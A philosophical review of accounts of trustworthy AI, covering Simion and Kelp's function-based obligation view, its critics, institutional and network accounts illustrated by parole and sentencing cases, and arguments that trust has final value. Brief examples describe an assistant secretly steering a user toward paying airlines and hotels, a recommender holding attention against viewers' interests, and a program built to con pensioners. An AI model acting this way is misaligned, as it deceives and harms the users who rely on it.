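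Their own definition gives a better result. Suppose, using invented figures, that the faulty program finds 95% of rare tumours and no ordinary ones, while a normal program finds 95% of both. The faulty program's design does not require it to find ordinary tumours. But programs of this kind continue to exist because they recognise tumours, so it has an acquired obligation to find ordinary ones too, and this obligation overrides its design. The two programs have equally strong dispositions to find rare tumours, but the faulty one has no disposition to find ordinary ones. A hospital that wanted a trustworthy program would surely include ordinary tumours among the tasks that matter. The faulty program therefore falls below the threshold, although it works as its designers intended.

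Simion and Kelp use the same method to decide which features belong on a list. A program that scores people's creditworthiness probably ought to be explainable, because people refused a mortgage need to know why in order to improve their score. They think a diagnostic program need not be very explainable to patients, because explanations are meant to produce understanding, and laypeople will understand little of a complicated diagnosis however thorough the explanation. Explainability therefore makes some systems trustworthy but is irrelevant for others, and a single list of features could not show this difference.

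The method is less useful for the first system of its kind, which has no history of success. Its obligations would have to come from its design alone, so even a badly designed system would meet all of them. Simion and Kelp raise the same problem for Hawley. They could reply that the new system belongs to some older and wider kind, but with a general-purpose agent it is hard to say which.

### A recommender that does its job

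Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts their treatment of the cancer program but doubts that it extends to most other AI. The cancer program has a representational function, meaning that it is meant to get something right about the world. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, by contrast, is meant to write useful code, and YouTube's recommender is meant to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. The recommender favours the video most likely to keep a viewer watching, even when another is more like what she has been watching. Researchers have linked this to the number of conspiracy videos it suggests.

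Carter presents Simion and Kelp with a dilemma. If only representational functions create the relevant obligations, then most AI systems cannot be trustworthy, and a harmless coding tool is no more trustworthy than the recommender. If other functions count too, then a recommender that is as good as possible at keeping people watching is maximally trustworthy, which Carter regards as plainly wrong.

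Rune Nyrup, another philosopher who responded to the original paper, focuses on the second half of the dilemma. Some credit-scoring programs are very accurate overall but less accurate for small minorities, because the most efficient way to fit the majority can be to treat unusual cases as noise. Lenders use these programs to limit defaults, and the programs can do that well while treating some groups badly. Nyrup also compares a recommender whose designers tried to reduce polarisation but managed it only slightly with one whose designers cared only about engagement. The first partly fails at one of its functions and the second succeeds at its only function, so the second would count as more trustworthy, which seems backwards. He suggests that Simion and Kelp were misled by thinking about simple tools. A knife's function is usually to do what its user wants, whereas companies often build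 digital systems to serve interests opposed to the user's.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply to four critics. They allow all functions to count, and so accept that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. It is not trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories or doing what is morally right, because it has no function of doing either. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. The act is abhorrent, but his readiness to carry it out counts in favour of his being a trustworthy gang member.

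This reply is consistent, but it gives up part of the account's purpose. Simion and Kelp set out to explain what policymakers and developers want when they ask for trustworthy AI, and Nyrup observes that recommenders and biased scoring programs are exactly the cases that made people ask for it. A regulator who applied the account to YouTube would learn only that the recommender does what the company needs it to do. Simion and Kelp let people's practical interests affect which of a system's existing obligations matter in a given context, but those interests cannot add new obligations. On their account the recommender has no obligation to leave viewers well informed, so viewers' interests cannot make that task count.

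### Obligations from social roles

Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but he proposes that the obligations come from the norms that should govern a system's role in a social practice, given any changes the system brings to that practice. Following the philosopher Sally Haslanger, he understands a social practice as a learned pattern of behaviour that lets people coordinate and hold one another to account through shared meanings. Medical diagnosis is one such practice. A remark about a biopsy counts as a diagnosis only if the right kind of person makes it in the right setting. It must then meet certain standards of evidence, and it entitles the patient to treatment.

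A system takes part in a practice if it does something that plays the same role as one of the practice's meaningful actions, or if it contributes to what the people in the practice do. A fully automatic diagnostic program and one that only advises a doctor therefore both take part in diagnosis. Nyrup argues that the program need not have the same obligations as the doctor, because the people around it can make up for what it lacks. As a first approximation, he says the right norms are those that would best allow the practice as a whole to achieve its social function.

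One function of diagnosis is to help patients make their own decisions, which they can't do unless somebody explains what they have and what it may lead to. The program has no obligation to explain this if doctors still understand the patient's condition well enough to do it themselves, but it acquires one if they have left so much of their thinking to the program that they no longer understand the case. This account of explanation is more convincing than Simion and Kelp's, because a patient can want to know what her diagnosis means for her even if she couldn't understand how the program works.

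Nyrup calls his view "modest anthropocentrism". An AI system's obligations resemble those of a human in a similar role, but the system can have them without being conscious or morally responsible. He admits that the view is unfinished. Many practices partly serve unjust ends, and a program that supported such a practice would not deserve to be called trustworthy. He suggests that a practice might have to benefit everyone, or let people hold one another properly accountable, to count as a social practice.

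Kelp and Simion reply that Nyrup's proposal does not deal with YouTube's recommender. If the social function of recommending videos is to find things people will watch, the recommender may serve that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. If only beneficial patterns count as social practices, recommending videos may not be one, and the recommender gets no obligations from it. Nyrup could say instead that moral norms apply to whatever takes a human-like role in a practice, but then they would apply to the machines that replaced factory workers, which Kelp and Simion find implausible. They agree that the recommender's effects are a moral reason to modify it, use it with caution or stop using it. But they think these norms are for the people who run and use the system and have no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

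The first two points seriously weaken the proposal as it stands. Kelp and Simion's division between moral norms for people and functional norms for machines is tidy, but under it, calling the recommender "untrustworthy" no longer expresses the criticism most people want to make of it.

Roles raise a further difficulty for Nyrup. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) point out that what honesty demands depends on the relationship. They give the example of a man who notices that a draft contract gives him 17% of his new business partner's profits, when the two had agreed on 16%. They think a business partner isn't entitled to have him point this out, but a friend would be. They argue that because the social role of AI systems is underspecified, it is unclear which norms of honesty apply to them. If Nyrup is right, the obligations of AI systems in general would be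 unclear for the same reason. An assistant that someone consults about both her tax return and her marriage might be standing in for an accountant, a counsellor or a friend, each of whom would owe her different things.

### Whether a function can create an obligation

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi grants that the account explains why the usual features belong on the lists, but objects that it counts only obligations. Suppose two devices are equally disposed to navigate vehicles, but only the first has an obligation to do so. Choi thinks the second is at least as trustworthy, and perhaps more so, since it does this without having to. Such actions, which are good but go beyond duty, are called supererogatory. He adds that an artificial general intelligence could pick up helpful new functions through its surroundings, rather than from its design or history.

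Kelp and Simion reply that most philosophers who write about supererogation think there is some sort of obligation to perform supererogatory acts, even if nobody may enforce it. They also describe two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker each week. A parent may prefer that nursery, but it is not more trustworthy. If it served more fruit instead, it might seem more trustworthy, but only because nurseries ought to feed children well. The sticker example is persuasive and suggests that people can value what goes beyond duty without taking it as a sign of trustworthiness. The navigating devices do not seem to threaten the account much either, because it is hard to see why having no duty to navigate would make a device a more trustworthy navigator.

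Choi's other objection is harder to answer. He imagines that a bioengineer designs a human being to navigate vehicles, with a mind set on doing so, and that this person survives because she is good at it. She still has no obligation to navigate, so Choi asks why a navigation program with a similar history would have one. He considers several possible answers, including that the program has a goal of navigating well and would be irrational not to pursue it. He rejects this one because it shows what is rational for the program, not what it is obliged to do.

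Kelp and Simion reply that having a function does not oblige a thing to fulfil it in all circumstances. A satellite navigation device that nobody installs in a car breaks no obligation, because it ought to guide people only when it is working normally in normal conditions. This reply corrects Choi's statement of their view but does not answer his example, since the bioengineered woman could be in normal conditions and still be free to take up gardening.

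Carter offers a better defence, though he is not writing about Choi. He dismisses as uncharitable the complaint that having obligations takes a mind just as having goodwill does. Many human obligations do depend on human psychology, but Simion and Kelp need only the weaker kind of "ought" that applies to hearts. Denying that it applies to AI would mean denying that AI has functions or that functions set any standards. *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) cites Carter in support of the doubt that AI can have obligations, but he raised that doubt only to reject it. On his reading, neither Choi's navigator nor the program has the kind of obligation that binds persons, and the program has only a standard by which it works well or badly. This saves the definition, but it makes "obligation" mean much less than it usually does, which affects how much meeting one could be worth.

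### Goodwill and betrayal

In an earlier response, Fei Song defends the goodwill account that Simion and Kelp reject. She argues that the account does not permanently rule out trustworthy AI, since future systems might have wills of the right kind, and that many philosophers already deny that present AI is trustworthy. For now, she would apply the word "trustworthy" to the network of people and institutions around a system and ask only that the software be reliable. She also thinks Simion and Kelp's view has the absurd consequence that AI can betray people, because if AI can be trustworthy, people can trust it, and if they can trust it, it can betray them.

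Kelp and Simion reconstruct this argument and reject one step, the assumption that it is permissible to trust anyone who is trustworthy. A prankster might plant misleading evidence that a trustworthy woman is a fraud. She would still be trustworthy, but nobody who saw the evidence ought to trust her. Kelp and Simion are right about this, but it hardly answers the worry, because they clearly do want people to trust good diagnostic programs in ordinary cases.

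They also question the claim that betrayal by AI is absurd. The colleague in Hawley's lunch example betrays nobody if he stops bringing extra food, because people were entitled only to predict that he would bring it. Kelp and Simion conclude that betrayal requires an expectation based on a norm, and there are norms for how an AI system should work. On this view, however, a new kettle that fails to boil water betrays its owner. Most people would say that betrayal requires something more, which the goodwill account was meant to capture. Kelp and Simion's better point is that trust may not require a risk of betrayal. Even believers who think that God could not betray them say that they trust God.

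Kelp and Simion then appeal to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck, and anyone who holds that trust in machines is impossible has to explain why they are all mistaken. One explanation would be Durán and Pozzi's suggestion that such talk is figurative. There is also a practical argument. Some programs already diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, but people may refuse to rely on programs they do not trust, so philosophers need an account on which trusting them can be rational. But the usefulness of trusting a program is weak evidence that the program is trustworthy, and evidence of its reliability might reassure people just as well.

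The two sides may be closer than this exchange suggests. Song and colleagues report that Kelp and Simion, in their general work on trustworthiness, accept that goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but don't consider it necessary. Song and colleagues praise Kelp and Simion's account for distinguishing trustworthiness from reliability, but still hold that obligation requires more agency than present AI has.

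### What meeting an obligation is worth

Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness but mostly leave open whether it is worth having, so readers must largely infer what the account implies about its value. Simion and Willard-Kyle address this most clearly. They adopt the same definition and say that the obligations need not be ethical. A professional thief could be maximally trustworthy at fulfilling contracts for stolen goods, and they say this kind of trustworthiness "isn't morally valuable".

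It is useful to the thief's clients and bad for the people he robs. The same should hold for AI. If a criminal designs a program to talk pensioners out of their savings, a stronger disposition to fulfil that function makes the program better for him and worse for them. It would be strange to call the program good in one respect because it does what it ought to do. This suggests that fulfilling a function has no value of its own, and that its usefulness depends on whether the function serves a good end.

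A defender could try to build the good end into the definition. Simion and Kelp say that knives acquired their function partly because cutting benefited people, and the defender could add that the benefit must go to those who rely on the system. YouTube's recommender would then acquire no function from holding people's attention against their interests. But it would still have its design function, so the definition would also have to exclude harmful designs. Kelp and Simion do not do this. If they did, trustworthy systems would be good by definition, and the goodness would come from the benefits.

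Even when the end is good, the value could lie in the disposition, in meeting the obligations, or in the results. Kelp and Simion's uninstalled navigation device may have a perfect disposition although it has never guided anyone. Its owner might value it instrumentally, as she values a spare tyre, for the results it would produce if she needed it.

One of Simion and Willard-Kyle's examples seems to show that trustworthiness matters beyond reliability. Someone goes on holiday and entrusts her dog to George, who looks after it only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure he does. The dog is fine, yet Simion and Willard-Kyle say that her trust in George has not been fully successful, because he is not trustworthy. Something does seem to be missing, but it may only be counterfactual reliability, since George would have failed if his parents had been away. If his parents would never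 have let him fail, the owner has misjudged George, but neither she nor the dog has lost anything else.

The nursery example comes closest to showing that Kelp and Simion see value in trustworthiness. They say that a parent should prefer the nursery with more fruit, and that its greater trustworthiness is at least part of the reason. But the children also eat better there, which seems to be reason enough. To show that trustworthiness adds something, the example would have to compare two nurseries that are equally good for the children in every circumstance, when only one of them is meeting an obligation.

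If the two scan readers are equally reliable at everything they ought to do, the obligation account makes them equally trustworthy, with one possible exception. Kelp and Simion say that a trustworthy system also does its job in the way it was designed or selected to do it. One scan reader might therefore be more trustworthy because it finds tumours by the intended method, even if the other finds them just as reliably by an unplanned one. An unplanned method is a good reason to suspect hidden failures, but once those have been ruled out, it is hard to see what a patient gains from the intended method.

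The account is therefore better at specifying what an AI should be reliable at than at showing that something beyond reliability matters. If two credit-scoring programs are equally accurate but only one explains its refusals, an applicant is better off with that one, and Simion and Kelp can say why explaining is part of its job. A defender of reliability can agree and count explanation among the things the program should do reliably. The obligation would give the applicant something more if it entitled her to demand an explanation from the program and complain when none came. But the program "ought" to explain only in the sense that a heart ought to pump or a knife ought to cut. That kind of "ought" gives nobody a claim against the program, so she would have to demand the explanation from the bank.

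## The view that trustworthiness belongs to the people and institutions around the system

A bank can owe an applicant an explanation even if its credit-scoring program cannot. Several philosophers have concluded that people who want trustworthy AI should assess programs together with the banks, courts, hospitals and software companies that make or use them. On this view, trustworthiness goes beyond reliability because people and institutions can answer to those a program affects, which a program cannot do on its own.

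### Between full agency and mere reliability

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, share Simion and Kelp's dissatisfaction with official lists of requirements and add that the people who write the lists don't explain why trustworthy AI is worth the resources it takes.

They think earlier accounts of trustworthy AI face a dilemma. Some reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents, which makes talk of trustworthy AI nonsense. Others let AI qualify, but only by equating trustworthiness with reliability. A good account would cover some AI systems without covering mere tools such as hammers. This fairly describes much of the debate, since Ryan's argument leads to the first result and redefining trustworthiness as reliable competence leads to the second.

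Their way out is to reconsider what an AI system is. Purves and colleagues describe present AI as a distributed, complex system embedded in an institution, and say this fits the definitions of regulatory bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When a parole board uses a program to score prisoners, the system would then include the staff who enter the data and the board members who read the score. If such a system can be trustworthy, they argue, it is trustworthy in the way that institutions are. It must meet three conditions:

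- It is competent at its assigned task.
- It responds to the morally salient facts, meaning the facts that bear on how people ought to make the decision.
- It publicly provides evidence of its competence and responsiveness.

They apply this account only to "qualification problems", which are decisions about whether someone qualifies for a beneficial or harmful treatment, such as parole, a mortgage or disability benefits. On their account, a film recommender is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. This restriction is awkward for the two scan readers, because finding a tumour is not the same as deciding who qualifies for something. A scan reader might become a candidate for trustworthiness only when the hospital started using its results to decide who gets early surgery. Patients would then have a new kind of complaint if the hospital rationed surgery unfairly. But many people would want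 a trustworthy scan reader even where surgery was plentiful, and the account does not cover what they want.

The three conditions develop an earlier account in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, by Purves and Davis. Purves and Davis adapt Jones's view that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Because it is unclear whether an institution can treat anything as a reason, they instead require that people have successfully designed its procedures and incentives so that its staff will do what the public counts on them to do.

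Purves and Davis use the example of the Rampart scandal in the Los Angeles Police Department, which implicated as many as 70 officers in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers. The department's own inquiry found that supervision was inadequate. Purves and Davis say this weakness would have made the department less trustworthy even if no officer had exploited it.

They therefore treat fear differently than Jones does. A strong internal affairs division makes a police department more trustworthy, even if some officers behave well only because they are afraid of getting caught. By the same reasoning, Potter's sexist employer is not trustworthy, but the system of employment law that restrains him may be.

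This account may reduce to reliability after all. A badly supervised department with a clean record has good tested reliability but poor counterfactual reliability, and Purves and Davis may be criticising only the latter. The later version is less open to this objection because it refers to morally salient facts, and a system could reliably predict an outcome without responding to them. The demand for public evidence also goes beyond reliability, since an institution could work perfectly in secret.

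### A parole decision

Purves and Davis mention a case from the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, in which a New York prisoner was refused parole because a risk-assessment program had used data with a significant error. Prisoners in such cases cannot prove that an error changed their score, because the company that owns the program keeps its workings secret.

The program may have been very good at predicting which prisoners would reoffend. In this case it may even have calculated the right score for the history it was given, but that history was wrong. Purves and Davis count reliable procedures for gathering and evaluating evidence as part of an institution's competence, and say that an institution using such programs needs clear procedures for dealing with failures. The parole system did badly on both counts, however good the program was.

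To respond to the morally salient facts, the board would at least have to judge the man on his actual record. It may also have to ignore some facts that help predict reoffending. Purves and Davis borrow an example from Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar. Suppose that people who left school early are more likely to reoffend, and that Black people are more likely to have left early because their schools were worse. A program that used this information could be accurate, but a board that relied on it would be treating people worse because others had treated them unfairly. A board that responded to the morally salient facts would need to notice this, and it could not do so by checking the program's accuracy.

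Public evidence would have to convince both the prisoner and everyone else. Purves and Davis recommend regular audits by outsiders and suggest that the law could forbid public bodies from buying software that nobody can audit. They describe obstacles to understanding a score, including trade secrecy, most people's lack of technical training, and officials' silence about how they use the score. Some machine-learning models are also too complex for even experts to understand. A government could deal with secrecy and silence by requiring disclosure, but complexity is harder to remove. The New York prisoner, however, did not need to understand the whole model. If the board had corrected the error and rerun the program, he could have seen whether the correction made a difference.

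Evidence from courts supports treating the institution as part of the system. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts. In pretrial hearings, the judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive measures, which helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A test of the program alone would not have revealed this. Interviews are poor evidence of how many defendants this harms, but they show that an accurate score would not guarantee a fair decision.

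### Goodwill, responsibility and ethical aims

Purves and Davis leave motives out of their account, but Fei Song requires goodwill from the people involved and only reliability from the software. In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song counts designers, companies and the surrounding social and legal institutions as parts of the network. In a later talk, *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI* (2024), Song adds that there must be well-established social systems for the use of AI.

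Kelp and Simion object that if people can trust a network, the network can also betray them, which seems no more or less plausible than betrayal by AI. This objection is not very persuasive, because a network contains people, who can certainly betray someone. If a company hides its scan reader's failures from patients, we can explain the patients' anger without a theory of betrayal by networks.

Their other, stronger objection is that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and all the technology is reliable, a point familiar from discussions of systemic racism. Song's account implies that people should trust such a network. Hellman's example could easily be such a case, with conscientious designers, an accurate program and a well-meaning parole board. Song requires well-established social systems, but this would exclude the case only if those systems also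 had to be just. Purves and colleagues handle it better because they ask whether the whole arrangement responds to what morally matters. It is also unclear what a prisoner gains from the designers' goodwill if audits and appeals would protect him whatever the designers felt.

Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (2025), also locate trustworthiness in a network, but they are mainly concerned with responsibility. They regard trust as a relation between people that extends to technology only by analogy. On their view, someone who trusts a program's output is trusting the process behind it and the people who organised that process. They add that even calling a model "reliable" is shorthand, because its reliability depends on how people built it, who is using it and for what purpose. This convenient shorthand makes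 human responsibility easy to overlook.

Caltagirone and colleagues deny that trust in institutions justifies trust in machines, because an institution is made of people, whereas a machine only has people behind it. Purves and colleagues could agree, since they treat the program as part of an institution, not an institution itself. The practical disagreement is about emphasis, as Caltagirone and colleagues want new regulation to address problems with AI's reliability instead of trying to increase trust in AI models.

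Zanotti and colleagues keep the word "trustworthy" for AI systems but build ethical aims into it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group, had called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues reply that the idea is meant to cover ethical matters that measures of performance leave out. They base this on the group's guidelines, which rest on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, and which list technical robustness and safety as just one of seven requirements. They would not extend the idea to lifts or thermostats, which are less autonomous and less opaque than AI and have less influence on important decisions.

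They also consider the simpler proposal of adding the ethical requirements to the meaning of "reliable". They worry that engineers would then treat ethical problems as design problems with technical solutions, and that people would escape responsibility. But Caltagirone and colleagues point out that calling the system trustworthy carries much the same risk. Some of what Zanotti and colleagues ask for, such as human oversight and continued assessment of a system in use, has to come from people anyway, so in practice their account is close to the network accounts.

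### The assistant and its developer

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, who work at Google, argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024) that someone who uses an AI assistant may be trusting both the assistant and its developer. They focus on assistants that can plan and carry out tasks for a user, which were still mostly hypothetical when they wrote. They say that trust in either party should depend on its competence and its alignment with the user's values and interests.

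An assistant and its developer can fail separately. An assistant that learned medicine from an online forum for non-experts might give dangerous advice that its developer never intended. Another assistant might seem to a user like a friend who books holidays to suit her, when its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. This assistant does what its developer wants, so it might be trustworthy at its job on Kelp and Simion's account, like YouTube's recommender. Manzini and colleagues can explain the problem more directly, because they count the developer's conflict of interest as a reason not to trust either of them. A defender of reliability could still say that the assistant is simply unreliable at finding the best holiday for the user. That seems right about the holiday, but it doesn't settle who should fix the problem.

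Manzini and colleagues want users to have three kinds of evidence. Developers should test the assistant for safety and study how people use it. They should also be open about how they work, for example by publishing their methods for assessing risk. Outside bodies should check these claims and give users ways to seek redress, because a company's commercial interests may conflict with its promises.

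They add that good evidence reduces the need for trust. If a developer can demonstrate that an assistant meets a standard, users don't have to take the developer's word for it, though some uncertainty will remain with such complex systems. This complicates Purves and colleagues' demand for public evidence, because the better an institution meets that demand, the less trust people need in order to rely on it. Reducing the need for trust may therefore be much of the benefit of a trustworthy institution.

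Responsibility is also harder to assign when there are many parties, which Manzini and colleagues call the problem of "many hands". One company may build a model and another may turn it into an assistant. If the assistant causes harm, the first company may not have foreseen how the second would use its model, and the second may have no access to the model's inner workings. Larger networks make the problem worse. *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI* includes in its network people and organisations outside the AI industry that influence public trust. This may describe well how trust arises, but a person with a complaint needs to know which of them has to answer it. She may find nobody if she is running a free, downloaded model on her own computer.

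### Correcting errors and giving reasons

The most obvious benefit of trustworthy institutions is that they find and correct errors. A prisoner who can see what a parole board has recorded about him may notice a mistake that an auditor would miss. Trustworthy institutions may also gain more public cooperation. Purves and Davis cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people who regard legal authorities as legitimate are more likely to say that they obey the law and ask the authorities for help. The police need such cooperation to solve crimes. Harper and Weber (2023) similarly argue that the public is more likely to support automated decisions if the institutions in charge meet their responsibilities to the people they serve. However, Purves and Davis acknowledge that an institution could also win support by deceiving people into thinking it is trustworthy.

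A defender of reliability can accept that correcting errors is valuable, because it makes the whole arrangement more reliable. To test whether anything else matters, imagine two parole boards. The open board's program leads to eight wrongful refusals in every 100 decisions, but prisoners can see their data and challenge it at a hearing, which corrects three of the eight. The closed board gives no hearings or reasons, but it has a better program that leads to only five wrongful refusals. Each board therefore wrongly refuses five prisoners in 100, and we can suppose this would remain true in all relevant circumstances.

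Purves and Davis give a reason to prefer the open board. They draw on public reason, an idea developed by John Rawls and others, which requires those who exercise state power to justify it on grounds that reasonable people could accept. Reuben Binns has applied this idea to algorithms, arguing that decision-makers must be able to account for a system's outputs by standards that all reasonable people could accept. On this view, the board owes a prisoner its reasons because it is using force against him, whether or not its decision is correct.

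The prisoners whom the boards rightly refuse are the best test of this claim. Giving them reasons would not expose an error, because there was none, yet it still seems wrong to keep a man in prison for another two years without telling him why. Prisoners whom the boards wrongly refuse also need someone who can hear their complaint, admit the mistake and make amends. A low error rate makes such complaints rarer but doesn't resolve the ones that remain.

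Eric Loomis made a complaint of this kind in Wisconsin. After his conviction in 2013, a judge consulted a program called COMPAS, which rated him at high risk of reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed because the program's method was a trade secret. He argued that the court had denied him both an individualised sentence and an accurate, reliable process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. That settled the legal question in his case, but the state may still have owed him a better explanation.

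People may want reasons partly because institutions often make mistakes, and may keep wanting them out of habit when a philosopher stipulates that there are no mistakes. A sceptic might say this is the whole explanation, but it accounts less convincingly for why a prisoner who accepts that the board's decision was right might still resent its silence.

The right to reasons also has limits. If the closed board wrongly refused only two prisoners in 100 and the open board wrongly refused five, many prisoners would prefer the closed board, and an explanation would do little to make up for wrongly keeping three more people in prison. The right is strongest where an institution has power over people who cannot go elsewhere, as prisons and benefits offices do, and much weaker for a program that recommends films.

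### Whether this changes the subject

One objection to the institutional account is that it concerns courts and companies, when the question was about AI. Ryan, who thinks AI can only be reliable, also wants the organisations that use it to be trustworthy. Perhaps the institutional account disagrees with him only about what the term "AI" refers to. If so, under Dorsch and Deroy's rule about language, it would be clearer to speak of a trustworthy institution that uses a reliable program.

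Purves and colleagues can reply that the AI system is the whole arrangement, including the institution. This reply is rather weak, because defining the system this way cannot show that the program itself needs anything more than reliability. Purves and Davis say that anyone who doubts that institutions can be trustworthy may call the property "quasi-trustworthiness", since it affects an institution's legitimacy whatever people call it.

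A better reply is that an institution's ability to answer for its decisions depends partly on the program it uses. A parole board cannot show a prisoner whether an error affected his score if the program keeps no record of its inputs or the board's contract with the supplier forbids disclosure. Two programs could therefore be equally reliable even though only one lets the board give prisoners the answer it owes them.

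The same is true of the two scan readers. Suppose they are equally reliable, but only one keeps records that the hospital can use to work out what happened when the program misses a tumour. An injured patient is better off with that program, but only if the hospital is willing to investigate and tell her what it finds. The objection is right that the hospital, not the program, owes her an answer, but the choice of program can still determine whether she gets one.

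## The view that trustworthiness is worth having for its own sake

A bolder view is that trustworthiness has final value, meaning that it would be good in a person or a machine even if nothing further came of it. Good records, by contrast, are valuable because of what a hospital can do with them when a program misses a tumour. The few arguments that come closest to supporting this view of trustworthiness mostly concern trust between people. Carolyn McLeod, author of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, remarks that philosophers have said comparatively little about whether trust is worthwhile in itself. Most of them write about what it produces, such as cooperation and knowledge.

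### Threats, lies and the egoist

Simpson (2023) gives one of the fullest arguments for this view in *Trust: A Philosophical Study*. He accepts that trust is extremely useful and calls it an "agency multiplier", because people who trust well can learn and do far more than they could alone. But he gives two reasons to think its usefulness is only part of its value.

One reason for this view comes from comparing trust with other ways of getting people to do what you need, such as threats, deception and manipulation. Trust often works better than these, but not always. Authoritarian governments and abusive relationships can last for years, and a threat may be surer when the other person is easily tempted and would gain by betraying you. If trust were only a means, someone with a surer method would lose nothing by using that instead. Simpson thinks she would lose something, because she would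 be treating the other person as a tool and corrupting their relationship. He concludes that there is a general presumption in favour of relying on people through trust.

This doesn't quite follow, because the loss might come from what is wrong with threats and lies rather than from anything good in trust. Hawley's office worker who lives off a colleague's leftovers neither trusts nor threatens that colleague, and nothing seems to be missing.

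Another of Simpson's examples is more persuasive. You ask a stranger the way to the railway station, he gives you a clear and sincere answer, and you thank him. Then you ask the person next to him the same question. You have insulted him, even though you haven't threatened or deceived anybody, because you have shown that you think he is dishonest or doesn't know what he is talking about. Failing to trust someone can therefore be a slight in itself, at least when he has just given you his word.

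Simpson's other reason concerns an egoist, who cares about other people's welfare only as far as it affects her own. She can recognize all the ways trust is useful, and may even be especially keen on it, since she wants the benefits of cooperation and knows that she can't do everything herself. Yet something is clearly wrong with her dealings with others. Simpson says that she lives among other people but not "with" them. He argues that if she can accept everything in an account of the value of trust, the account must have left something out.

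An obvious reply is that the egoist's fault is her lack of concern for others, which shows nothing about trust. Whether this reply works depends on how closely trust and concern are connected, and Simpson's description of what the egoist misses partly connects them.

### Respect and friendship

Simpson names two goods that trust involves apart from its usefulness. One is respect. A woman who trusts her neighbour treats him as someone who can choose freely and act on his commitments. She can tell him openly that she is counting on him, whereas a deception works only if it stays hidden. She also appeals to his sense of what he ought to do, which a mere threat doesn't do. He can usually see that she trusts him, so her trust also shows him her respect. An egoist can exploit this by pretending to hold people in esteem to get them to cooperate, but this works only because real trust expresses respect.

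The other good is a trusting relationship. Simpson imagines that Aisha trusts Brett to pick up the children from school. She shows him respect, but the two need not be close. Friends, by contrast, trust each other without any particular task in mind. Each is open to being hurt by the other and cares about the other's pleasures and sorrows. The egoist cannot gain this good by pretending to care, because caring about the other person is part of it.

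Trust of this kind also invites trust in return. If Brett offers to change a tyre on Aisha's car and she trusts him to do it, the fitting response is to change it, and it would be odd for him to ask her to change one of his. But if Aisha simply trusts Brett, the natural response is for him to trust her.

Friendship supports final value more strongly than respect does. Two people who did not trust each other would hardly be friends, so trust is not just a way of gaining a friendship or announcing one. Trust that expresses respect is open to the objection that it is only as valuable as its message, like a letter of thanks. The argument from friendship avoids this objection, though it is not decisive against respect either, since Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples show that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relation to something else.

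### Trust as an invitation

Cohen (2023), in *The Nature and Practice of Trust*, argues that trust is an "intrinsic good", worth pursuing apart from its benefits. He disagrees with the political scientist Margaret Levi, who wrote that trust is neither good nor bad. Cohen thinks she missed its value because she took trust to be an expectation about what someone will do. Suppose a business expects a supplier to deliver on time and skips the contract because the risk is low. On Levi's account, the business has only weighed a probability against a benefit. The supplier may not even know that the business trusts it, so there is no relationship that could have value.

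On Cohen's account, trust begins when A invites B to accept an obligation to do something. Once B accepts, perhaps by making a promise or taking on a role such as a doctor's, B owes A the action. By relying on that commitment, A treats B as a moral agent, someone whom commitments can move to act. Cohen thinks trust is good because it shows B this respect. He says that by trusting people we also include them in a moral community, which he defines as the people willing to rely on one another's commitments.

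Distrust without good reason shuts people out of that community. Cohen repeats an example that the philosopher Jason D'Cruz took from Barack Obama's memoir. As a young man, Obama got into a lift behind an older woman in his grandparents' building. She became agitated, told the manager he was following her, and refused to apologise when she learned he lived there. Her distrust harmed him even if he lost nothing else.

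Cohen does not think we must trust everyone. Nobody should trust him to repair a car, he says, because he doesn't know how. He adds that people who have shown themselves untrustworthy disqualify themselves from this sort of respect.

Simpson takes a more generous view, using an example from *Les Misérables*. Bishop Myriel takes in a former convict, Jean Valjean, who steals his silver and runs off. When the police bring Valjean back, the bishop denies that there was any theft, gives him the candlesticks as well, and reminds him of his promise to become an honest man, which Valjean never made. Simpson counts this as trust that goes far beyond what anyone could have asked of the bishop, even though Valjean is plainly untrustworthy at the time. If Simpson is right, trust can be valuable even when the other party does not deserve it.

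### Trusting well as an achievement

A more abstract argument treats trust as something that people can do well or badly. Carter, who raised the problem of YouTube's recommender, has compared trusting someone with shooting an arrow. A shot succeeds if it hits the target, and trust succeeds if the other person does what she was trusted to do. An archer may hit the target through skill or because of a lucky gust of wind, and people can likewise trust successfully through good judgement or by luck. Trust that succeeds because of the truster's competence is called "apt". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds an argument for final value on this idea:

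1. Apt trust is a success that comes from competence.
2. A success that comes from competence is an achievement.
3. Achievements have final value.
4. Therefore apt trust has final value.

The weak premise is that achievements have final value, because it has to cover trivial achievements and evil ones, such as a perfectly executed burglary. A more cautious premise would be that some achievements have final value, but the conclusion would then follow only if someone showed that apt trust is one of them. The encyclopedia describes this as an open problem.

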